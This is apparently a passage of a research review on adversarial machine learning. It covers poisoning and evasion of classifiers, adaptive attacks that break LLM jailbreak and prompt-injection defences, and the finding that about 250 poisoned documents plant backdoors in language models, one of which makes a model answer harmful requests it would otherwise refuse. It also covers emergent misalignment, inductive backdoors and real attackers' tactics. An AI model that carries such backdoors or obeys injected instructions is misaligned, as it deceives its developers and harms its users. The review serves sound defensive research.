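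Attackers can also use less traffic by taking more time. Huang and colleagues report that when the detector retrained every week, increasing the chaff by 5 or 15 per cent a week hid many more floods within a few weeks. Increases of 1 or 2 per cent took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. An attack budget for a system that retrains should therefore state how long the attack may last.

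### Which missing knowledge costs a poisoner most

The SpamBayes and traffic experiments mostly varied what the attacker knew about the data. Suciu and colleagues used their FAIL model to vary features, algorithm, training examples and leverage separately. Their poisoning attack is designed to change how the system classifies one chosen item without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. The attacker can add examples to the training set but cannot choose their labels.

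Suciu and colleagues' targets included Drebin, a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps using 545,333 features. The attacker wanted one malicious app to pass as harmless and could add up to 425 apps to the training set, or 0.5 per cent of it. Suciu and colleagues made 1,717 attempts with each kind of attacker. The attacker trained a surrogate detector from whatever it knew, tried the attack on the surrogate, and attacked Drebin only if that worked.

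| What the attacker lacks | Success on the surrogate | Success on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Knowledge of 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knowledge of 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| The learning algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| The algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% |
| 90% of the training apps | 69% | 27% |
| All of the training apps, but has 43,865 similar ones | 36% | 29% |
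| The ability to change about 60% of the features | 32% | 32% |

Hiding features reduced the attacker's success the most. An attacker that knew three-fifths of the features kept a quarter of its original success rate, whereas one that used the wrong learning algorithm kept two-thirds. The attacker also could not tell that its surrogate was misleading. With 20 per cent of the features, it would expect to succeed 79 per cent of the time but would actually succeed 3 per cent of the time. It would discover the problem if it could find out how the real detector responded, so the protection depends partly on withholding that feedback.

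The attacker also succeeded less often under several limits at once than under one. An attacker who could change only some of the features succeeded 32 per cent of the time with all the training apps, and 16 per cent of the time with only a tenth of them.

The same limits hardly affected a neural network that classified small colour photographs. A fully informed attacker succeeded on 70 per cent of its targets, and the limited attackers on 62 to 78 per cent. Randomness in training alone produced a difference of 8 percentage points between the fully informed attacker's prediction and the result, so the attackers' ranking means little. Hiding the outer part of each image, which held about two-thirds of the features, left the success rate at 71 per cent. Suciu and colleagues explain that the edges of a picture are less specific to what it shows. Hiding features seems to help only when they contain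 information that the attacker cannot get from the visible ones.

Limiting what an attacker controls can work even if the attacker knows everything. Two other systems illustrate this. One predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, partly from Twitter posts. A fully informed attacker who could post tweets, but could not change the vulnerability databases the system also used, succeeded in only 6 per cent of attempts. The other system predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. Attackers succeeded 63 per cent of the time in one scenario, but only 5 per cent in another where they could influence fewer features.

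Restricting which pixels the attacker could change did not help the image classifier. But where a limit on control does work, it fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than secrecy does. Suciu and colleagues suggest that designers take features from uncorrelated sources, so that no single attacker can change most of them.

### When a surrogate is good enough

Evasion through a surrogate was much more sensitive to missing knowledge. Suciu and colleagues attacked a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.95 per cent accuracy, 100 times with each kind of attacker. An attacker who knew everything succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

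| Attacker's limitation | Success on the surrogate | Success on the real network |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot see 32% of the image | 67% | 3% |
| Surrogate has one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Surrogate has a narrower layer | 82% | 20% |
| Has 70% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| Can change only 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Can change only 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Can change only 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

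When the attacker lacked just 30 per cent of the training images, its success rate fell from 80 to 18 per cent. This contradicts an earlier study by Papernot and others, in which surrogate attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time and the surrogate's architecture hardly mattered. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, because the attacker in the earlier study had expanded its dataset by a non-random method that produced a closer copy of the victim's model.

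Both results can be right, since neither shows that surrogate attacks work or fail in general. A designer who relies on keeping the model secret therefore has to consider how good a copy an attacker could make. The third type of limit in the table restricts which pixels the attacker can change. It had a threshold at 62 per cent of the image, where the attacker did as well as when free to change every pixel.

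### Defences tested against fixed attacks

The screening defence for SpamBayes rejects training emails that do too much damage to a trial filter, and its measured success depended heavily on the attack used to test it. It stopped every dictionary attack, but it did much worse against the focused attack, which targets a single email. Nelson found that it rejected only 7 per cent of the focused attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25 per cent when the attacker knew them all. In the second case, 79 per cent of the targets were still classified as spam or unsure. The defence measures damage to a sample of ordinary mail, and the target email may not resemble anything in that sample.

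Suciu and colleagues designed their poisoned examples to do little measurable damage on their own. They tried the screening defence on 97 successful attacks against the malware detector, and it caught none of the poisoned apps. The same basic defence had stopped every attack in a test eight years earlier, but it failed in this one because the attackers knew what it screened for. A version that was given the misclassified app and searched for the training examples responsible corrected 15 per cent of the attacks.

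Athalye and others in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, broke image-classifier defences that had passed their designers' own tests. Researchers in that field learned to test a defence with attacks that take account of how it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers on language models forgot this lesson. They tested most new defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections only with a fixed list of old attack prompts or an automated attack that ignored how the defence worked.

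Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 such defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, whereas most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to stop prompt injections by making the user's request stand out from untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against them as rarely as 1 per cent of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a third defence, which adds a specially optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks, two automated attacks succeeded 96 and 98 per cent of the time.

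They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. People succeeded in every scenario in this part of the study, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

A fixed list of old attack prompts is misleading because the designer can see it. The prompts were written to defeat older models, and a designer can adjust a defence until it blocks all of them without changing whatever made the model vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without the prompt-based defences.

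Automated attacks are also a weaker test for language models than for image classifiers. A program can alter a pixel slightly and measure whether the model's error rises, but words can't be adjusted so finely, and minor rewording can have large, unpredictable effects. One well-known automated attack sends about 256,000 queries to find a string of 20 tokens. Such an attack may fail because its search was poor, even if the defence is weak, so Nasr and colleagues want human attackers to be part of the test.

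Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten, not how much computation that would take. They justify this by distinguishing a cryptographic scheme, which would take more computation to break than anyone can perform, from a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary processors. An operator who mainly faces casual attackers might still benefit from a defence that takes a day to break, but the experiments do not measure that benefit. They also tested each defence separately, so the results do not show how well several would work together. The success rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed.

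### Two hundred and fifty documents

Most poisoning researchers state the budget as a percentage of the training data. This makes attacks on language models look harder as the models grow, because larger models train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, a budget of 0.1 per cent, as in one earlier study of language models, would be about 155,000 documents of typical length.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. They trained each combination three times,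 for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. Text was noticeably degraded once perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough for the backdoor to work.

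An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The last column of this table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the necessary share had stayed the same as for the smallest model:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
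| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share. The attack needed somewhat more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

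The result also held for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, even those that contained a similar phrase instead.

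This fits Manoj and Blum's theorem, in which the number of poisoned examples that is enough for a backdoor does not depend on the amount of clean data. The theorem does not explain why larger models needed no more documents, because its formula includes the VC dimension, which generally grows with network size. The finding is still consistent with the theorem, since fewer examples than the formula gives may be enough. Souly and colleagues point to evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by clean text.

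Percentages are still the right measure for some attacks. Nelson found that the size of the training set made little difference to his attacks on SpamBayes at a given percentage, so an inbox five times as large took about five times as many attack emails. Those emails had to change the scores of words that also occur in legitimate mail, and additional legitimate mail counteracts that change. Ordinary text hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger, so additional clean text provides almost no evidence about how the model should respond to the trigger. A threat model for poisoning should therefore give both the percentage and the number of poisoned examples. An attacker who publishes web pages can decide the number, but the percentage also depends on how much other text the developer collects.

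The planted behaviours were simple, and these experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough for a complicated one, such as making an agent take a harmful action in a particular situation. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying that number of documents to much larger models is an extrapolation. When Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching models on clean text alone, the backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the realistic safety training that developers normally do afterwards, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

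A constant number also changes what a defence has to achieve. The voting defence described earlier would need at least 500 separately trained models to guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents. A filter that removed 60 per cent of the poisoned documents would leave 100 out of 250, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments. But at the same removal rate, the attacker could get 250 through by producing 625.

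## Experiments on whether better generalisation brings more exposure

Tsipras and colleagues studied artificial data in which the weak features that made a classifier accurate were also the ones an adversary could reverse. Some of the same researchers then looked for such features in real photographs.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes and a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is

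- useful if E[ y·f(x) ] > 0
- robustly useful if E[ min over permitted changes δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature is useful but not robustly useful if it predicts the label on ordinary images but an adversary can flip it. The shape of a dog's ears is probably robust, while a faint texture that happens to be more common in pictures of dogs may not be.

To test whether such features matter, Ilyas and colleagues used the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which come in ten classes.

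1. They trained an ordinary network on the training images.
2. They chose a new label for each training image, either at random or by moving to the next class in a fixed order, which turns every "cat" into a "deer".
3. They altered each image slightly until the network gave it the new label. The budget was 0.5 in the 2-norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, that is about 2 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.
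4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered images with their new labels.
5. They tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

To a person, the new training set simply looks mislabelled. They also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds, and a budget of 3. These are the accuracies on normal test images:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
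|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels moved to the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. The last row is the harder test, because everything a person can see in those images is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned what cats look like from this data would call every cat in the test set a deer. The new network gave the shifted label on only 16.2 per cent of test images and the correct label on 43.7 per cent. It must therefore have relied mostly on the tiny alterations, and what it learned from them also worked on unaltered photographs.

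Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained network, which should ignore fragile features. A new network trained on images altered to fool this one learned little about the correct labels. With the shifted labels, its accuracy was 5.8 per cent, and it gave the shifted label 65.5 per cent of the time.

They also tried the reverse, using the adversarially trained network's internal representation to rebuild the training images so that the features it used were kept and the rest scrambled. Ordinary training on these images gave a standard accuracy of 85.4 per cent and a robust accuracy of 48.2 per cent against changes of up to 0.25. On the original images, robust accuracy was 4.5 per cent with ordinary training and 82.5 per cent with adversarial training. Changing only the data therefore recovered much of the robustness against changes of this size. It recovered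 less against changes of up to 0.5, where robust accuracy was 21.9 per cent, compared with 70.9 per cent for adversarial training.

The fragile features also help explain why attacks built on a surrogate work, since two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other network designs on the images with shifted labels. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

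### Leaks, copies and bugs

Other researchers published objections within months, several with new experiments.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attack had reconnected visible features with the labels. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its connection with the label, but if the attack moves it by 0.1 towards the new label, a faint connection returns that a network could learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features alone. It reached 23.5 per cent accuracy with the random labels, so some of the 63.3 per cent could come from this leak. With the shifted labels it reached only 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A change of 0.1 is too small to make a cat's feature point to another class, so the leak does not explain the result in the last row of the table.

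Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations are not necessary. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1 per cent of the test images right, then kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images got 49.7 per cent on the normal test. In another version, a network that recognised handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, so that a dress might become an "8". A second network trained on these pictures and labels then recognised 91 per cent of real digits. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that training on them partly copies that network.

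The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this restates their own hypothesis. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because it has learned that frogs appear on green backgrounds, and a second network can learn that useful association from the mistake. The second network would not be accurate if the copied features did not generalise. The reply is fair, though Wallace's results show that learning from wrong labels is less mysterious, and less specific to adversarial examples, than it first appeared.

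In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) found adversarial examples that do not use such features. His attack had to fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still gave the correct label. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, it fooled the target 98.6 per cent of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8 per cent. A standard attack with the same limit fooled the fresh network 52.1 per cent of the time. When Nakkiran trained a network on his images with shifted labels, it classified only 2.5 per cent of the normal test images correctly, so it had learned nothing useful from the alterations. This also counts against Wallace's explanation, because these labels were just as consistent with the original network's answers.

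Nakkiran then built a task with no fragile features: telling black squares from white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. A neural network was also robust after one pass through the data, but after training until it fitted 99.9 per cent of 10,000 examples, including wrong labels, it failed on almost every test image when pixels changed by 0.01. Here the vulnerability came from overfitting, and a network that generalised better would have been safer.

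Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also come from such bugs, but claim that fixing them would not be enough. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0 per cent with random labels and 33.4 per cent with shifted ones. They then attacked a network and checked whether four others, identical except for their random starting points, also responded to the change in the image. If those four hardly responded, they counted the attack as a bug.

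Using the loosest of three cutoffs, Crawford and colleagues found that bugs made up about 40 per cent of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2 per cent at 8/255. An attacker with a small budget often has to exploit a quirk of one network, while one with a larger budget can change features that many networks share. The team also tried a training method that favours solutions where small parameter changes have little effect. At 3/255 it reduced the share of bugs to 16 per cent, but accuracy under attack rose only from 3.7 to 7.5 per cent. The shared features remained the main weakness, and the average change needed to manipulate them stayed at 0.38 in the 2-norm, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

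The rebuilt "robust" images have held up less well. Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained on them had a robust accuracy of 2.0 per cent at 8/255, against 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained one, and saw signs that it had gone back to relying on fragile features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also question whether the fragile features are really features. They trained networks without labels, for example to fill in missing parts of a picture, and then tested how well a simple classifier could use what they had learned. On a smaller version of ImageNet, data containing only fragile features kept 65 per cent of the original images' usefulness for ordinary training with labels, but 7 per cent for one method without labels and 14 per cent for another. Li and colleagues regard such features as shortcuts tied to one way of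 training.

That matters for theories of what networks learn, and perhaps for attackers who train a surrogate differently from the victim. It does little to protect an ordinary classifier, because the shortcuts do generalise under the kind of training its owner used. Nakkiran points out that attackers can also use the shortcuts for poisoning. If someone imperceptibly alters every training image towards the next class and keeps the correct labels, the trained network should, by the symmetry of the labels, give shifted labels on 43.7 per cent of normal images. Checking the labels would reveal no errors, but the attacker must be able to edit the whole training set, which is far more control than most threat models allow.

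These experiments don't prove that a classifier must use fragile features to be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on a fragile feature, even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust rule exists.

### Accuracy and robustness on the benchmarks

Early comparisons suggested that more accurate models were easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su et al., 2018) found this tendency among 18 ImageNet classifiers. None of them had been adversarially trained, so the study compared models that were all weak against attack, to different degrees.

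Adversarial training has a generalisation problem of its own. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Overfitting was harming robustness, as it did with Nakkiran's squares. Stopping training at the peak matched the gains of nearly all the more complex methods published up to then.

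The best measurements now come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took all 186 of its adversarially trained models, published between 2018 and 2024, and looked up how well ordinary models do on the same images. The last column uses only the 90 models for which he found an ordinary network of exactly the same design:

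| Images and budget | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Standard accuracy lost against the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in the 2-norm | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

On every benchmark, robust models are on average less accurate on clean inputs than their ordinary counterparts, and the gap is largest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. Only one of the 90 robust models beat its counterpart, by 0.39 points. The matching is imperfect because some robust models had extra training data and Bunzel's ImageNet baselines use older training recipes, so the true gap may well be larger.

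Among the robust models, however, standard and robust accuracy rise together. The ten most robust models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have a mean standard accuracy of 93.7 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for all 98. The same is true on the other three benchmarks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and 75.3 per cent under attack. Schmidt and colleagues' 2018 network scored 87 and 47 per cent, although against a different attack. The best ordinary model classifies 99.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

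Whether better generalisation brings more exposure depends on which models are compared. Switching a given design from ordinary to adversarial training lowers its standard accuracy. But adversarial training with more data or a bigger network has usually improved both standard accuracy and robustness. The most accurate adversarially trained models are not the least robust, as they should be if generalising well were itself the weakness.

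How far this can go is the subject of *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images of varying quality, and fitted the results to a formula:

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the loss that remains however large N and D become. B and E depend on image quality, which is why improving the artificial images helps, in addition to generating more of them. A model designed using the formula reached 74 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, three points above the previous record.

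The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90 per cent. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The paper's best model used a little over 10²¹. This is a long extrapolation, and a better training method could change it, but it suggests that increasing scale alone is a poor plan.

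In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues then showed altered images to people and estimated that their answers also matched the original labels only about 90 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases the alteration had changed what the picture showed, such as a horse that no longer looked like a horse. The usual defence of the norm ball, that a small enough change does not change the true label, therefore fails for about one image in ten at the most popular budget. To score 100 per cent on this benchmark, a classifier would have to give labels that people disagree with.

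### Larger language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of scale by training models of many sizes from the same family as classifiers, on tasks including spam filtering. This avoided a problem with comparing commercial chatbots, which is that larger models usually get more safety training as well. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool without adversarial training, but they needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust when they received it.

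The evidence on poisoned fine-tuning is less favourable to large models. In *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 23 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data containing a small share of harmful examples. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, though Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that a backdoor took about the same number of documents at every model size. The results may differ because Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same data, so the larger models had no extra clean text to offset their faster learning. This does not explain the Gemma results.

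More capable models have often been worse at resisting instructions hidden in retrieved text. Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that the more capable models they tested tended to be more susceptible. Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) saw a similar tendency in *AgentDojo*, which tests agents on tasks such as email and banking. They suggest that weak models may appear safer because they obey the planted instruction but fail to carry it out. An attack that asks for a bank transfer, for example, counts as successful only if the agent makes the transfer. These success rates measure obedience and competence together, and a fair comparison would have to score them separately.

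Training can change how readily a model obeys instructions without changing its size. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritise the developer's instructions over instructions found in other text. The model became much harder to hijack, even with kinds of attack that were not in its training data. Resistance to new attacks also depends on generalisation, so better generalisation can help the defender. However, the tests used fixed collections of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues have since shown that such tests can be badly misleading.

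All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The studies support the claim that scale and safety training have separate effects better than they support any estimate of how exposed a current model is.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In the relabelling experiment, what a network learned from strange data carried over to normal data. Something similar can happen on a larger scale in fine-tuned language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of the model's answers were then classed as misaligned, such as dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not give such answers.

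In the controls, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Since the insecure code was identical, the difference must lie in whether the examples implied that the assistant was deceiving its user or helping with a lesson. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and it gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

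Their later work, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), fine-tuned models on data that looks harmless. A model fine-tuned to give outdated names for birds started to behave in other conversations as if it were the 19th century. Another was fine-tuned on 90 innocuous facts about a person, such as a liking for Wagner. Together the facts fit Adolf Hitler, and the model took on his persona. The paper also demonstrates inductive backdoors, in which the trigger does not appear in the training data. One model was trained to pursue the benevolent goals of the robot in the later *Terminator* films. When told the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, in which the robot is a killer, it adopted the killer's goals.

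An attacker who uses this method relies on the model to generalise from the poisoned examples, as Manoj and Blum's attacker does, but doesn't have to show the learner the trigger and the wrong label together. A filter that checks each of these examples for harmful content, or searches the data for a suspicious phrase, would find nothing.

Other groups have reproduced the basic effect. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even when the fine-tuning can make only a very simple adjustment to the model. The size of the effect is less certain. The paper also reports that scoring the same answers with a different judge or cutoff substantially changes the measured rate, and that a high score may partly reflect a general loss of ability. To address these problems, it presents a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned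 behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models towards misalignment and back several times. They reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial properties of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but in their experiments this rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

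The main explanation is that the model already contains something like a bad character, and that adopting it wholesale is easier than learning one narrow bad habit. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes two supporting findings by Soligo and others. Models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets change internally in nearly the same direction, and training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various training schedules but found no convincing solution that fitted the narrow data equally well with less broad damage. They could also use the model's internal activity before any fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would later get bad answers.

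*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to such a persona, and blocks them throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero (none of 2,100). Blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the directions cause the behaviour in the models tested, and a second group found a reduction at two other model sizes. But Rao and colleagues found that a different internal signature, taken from earlier work, did not consistently track the behaviour, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still calls the cause contested.

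A developer who does not know the cause of the misalignment might dilute the bad data or fine-tune again on good examples. *Knowingly Wrong* cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which both methods made the misalignment disappear from general tests, but it still appeared when a prompt resembled the original training data.

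## What attackers of deployed systems have done and what practitioners report

Attackers of deployed systems choose how much to learn about a target and how long to keep trying, whereas researchers set both for the adversary in an experiment. Attackers rarely publish their methods, so evidence about them comes from company logs, incident reports and surveys of practitioners.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

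In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for traces of the gradient-based attacks that researchers study most. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then went through the logs of a security company's phishing detector. A phishing page imitates a well-known website to steal passwords. This detector looks for such pages with several image classifiers, which check features such as logos and login forms, and passes any page it is unsure about to a human analyst. In July 2022, it was unsure about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers worked through these until they had found 100 that someone might have designed to fool the detector, which took about 4,600 pages. The others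 were simply unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. These are the tactics they found in the 100 pages:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
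| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades, and none requires knowledge of the model.

Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot be certain how anyone made these pages, since only the attacker knows whether a blurred logo came from a calculation or a guess. The sample may also miss the most skilful attackers, because a page that fooled the detector completely would have been confidently labelled harmless and never reached an analyst. The study is good evidence that crude tactics are common and sometimes work, but weak evidence that nobody uses anything better.

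Later papers have added little to this evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection, but relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others. Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep whichever works best, and repeat.

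### Getting past a whole system

The spammer in the theorems on queries sends a message and learns whether the filter blocked it. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include an employee of Facebook's owner Meta, describe a much less helpful opponent. Facebook checks a post in four layers:

1. Is a script or bot doing this?
2. Did the account get its access legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
3. Does the account behave like a normal user's?
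4. Does the content itself break the rules?

Most research on evasion concerns classifiers in the fourth layer. A spammer has to get through all four layers and usually cannot tell which one stopped an attempt. The system may also delay its response or respond differently to the same post at different times. The first layer is designed to stop anyone who sends many queries in a short time. This description of the system is the company's own, so outsiders cannot check how well the layers work.

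A contest in 2021 gives a rare look at attackers' effort. The contestants had 42 days to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. After each query, they saw the probability of phishing that the detector had calculated. Four teams fooled every detector with every page:

| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two Kaspersky scientists, who finished on day 42 |
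| 2nd | 343 | Not published |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated |

The team that made the fewest queries took the longest, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Elapsed time is also misleading, because the winners deliberately waited to see how the other teams were doing. The winners needed fewer than five queries for each combination of page and detector because they knew a great deal about how browsers display web pages. Limiting queries can slow an automated search, but the limit would have to be very low to stop attackers with that expertise.

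### What an intruder can see of a network detector

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, ask what an attacker could actually find out about a system that watches a company's network for intruders. Their attacker already controls a computer inside the network and wants to remain unnoticed. They consider five things it might know or control:

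- **Training data.** The company keeps them on a well-protected machine, or the supplier of the detector keeps them on its own network.
- **The trained model.** Very few machines can even contact the one that runs it. An attacker who took over that machine could switch the detector off and would have no need for subtle evasion.
- **Features.** An expert can guess some of them, because most detectors measure similar things, such as how long a connection lasts and how many bytes it carries.
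- **Feedback.** Alerts go to the administrator, so the attacker may have to wait days or weeks to see whether anyone reacts. It learns more if the system blocks suspicious traffic automatically, or if it can buy the same product and experiment at home.
- **Inputs.** The attacker can change its own traffic but cannot edit the numbers that the detector calculates from it. To make a connection look longer, for example, it has to add real delays without breaking its own malware.

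The most realistic attacker therefore changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and never sees the training data. Few of the published attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed were restricted in this way. Some relied on complete knowledge and others on unlimited queries.

They overstate one limit on attackers. An intruder can influence a detector that retrains on recent traffic by generating traffic, but they call this unfeasible for anyone who cannot inspect the training data, because the intruder cannot be sure that the detector will learn from that traffic. This uncertainty makes the attack less reliable but not impossible. Nelson's simulated attacker on the Abilene network hid many more floods by adding traffic, although the simulation assumed that the added traffic entered the training data.

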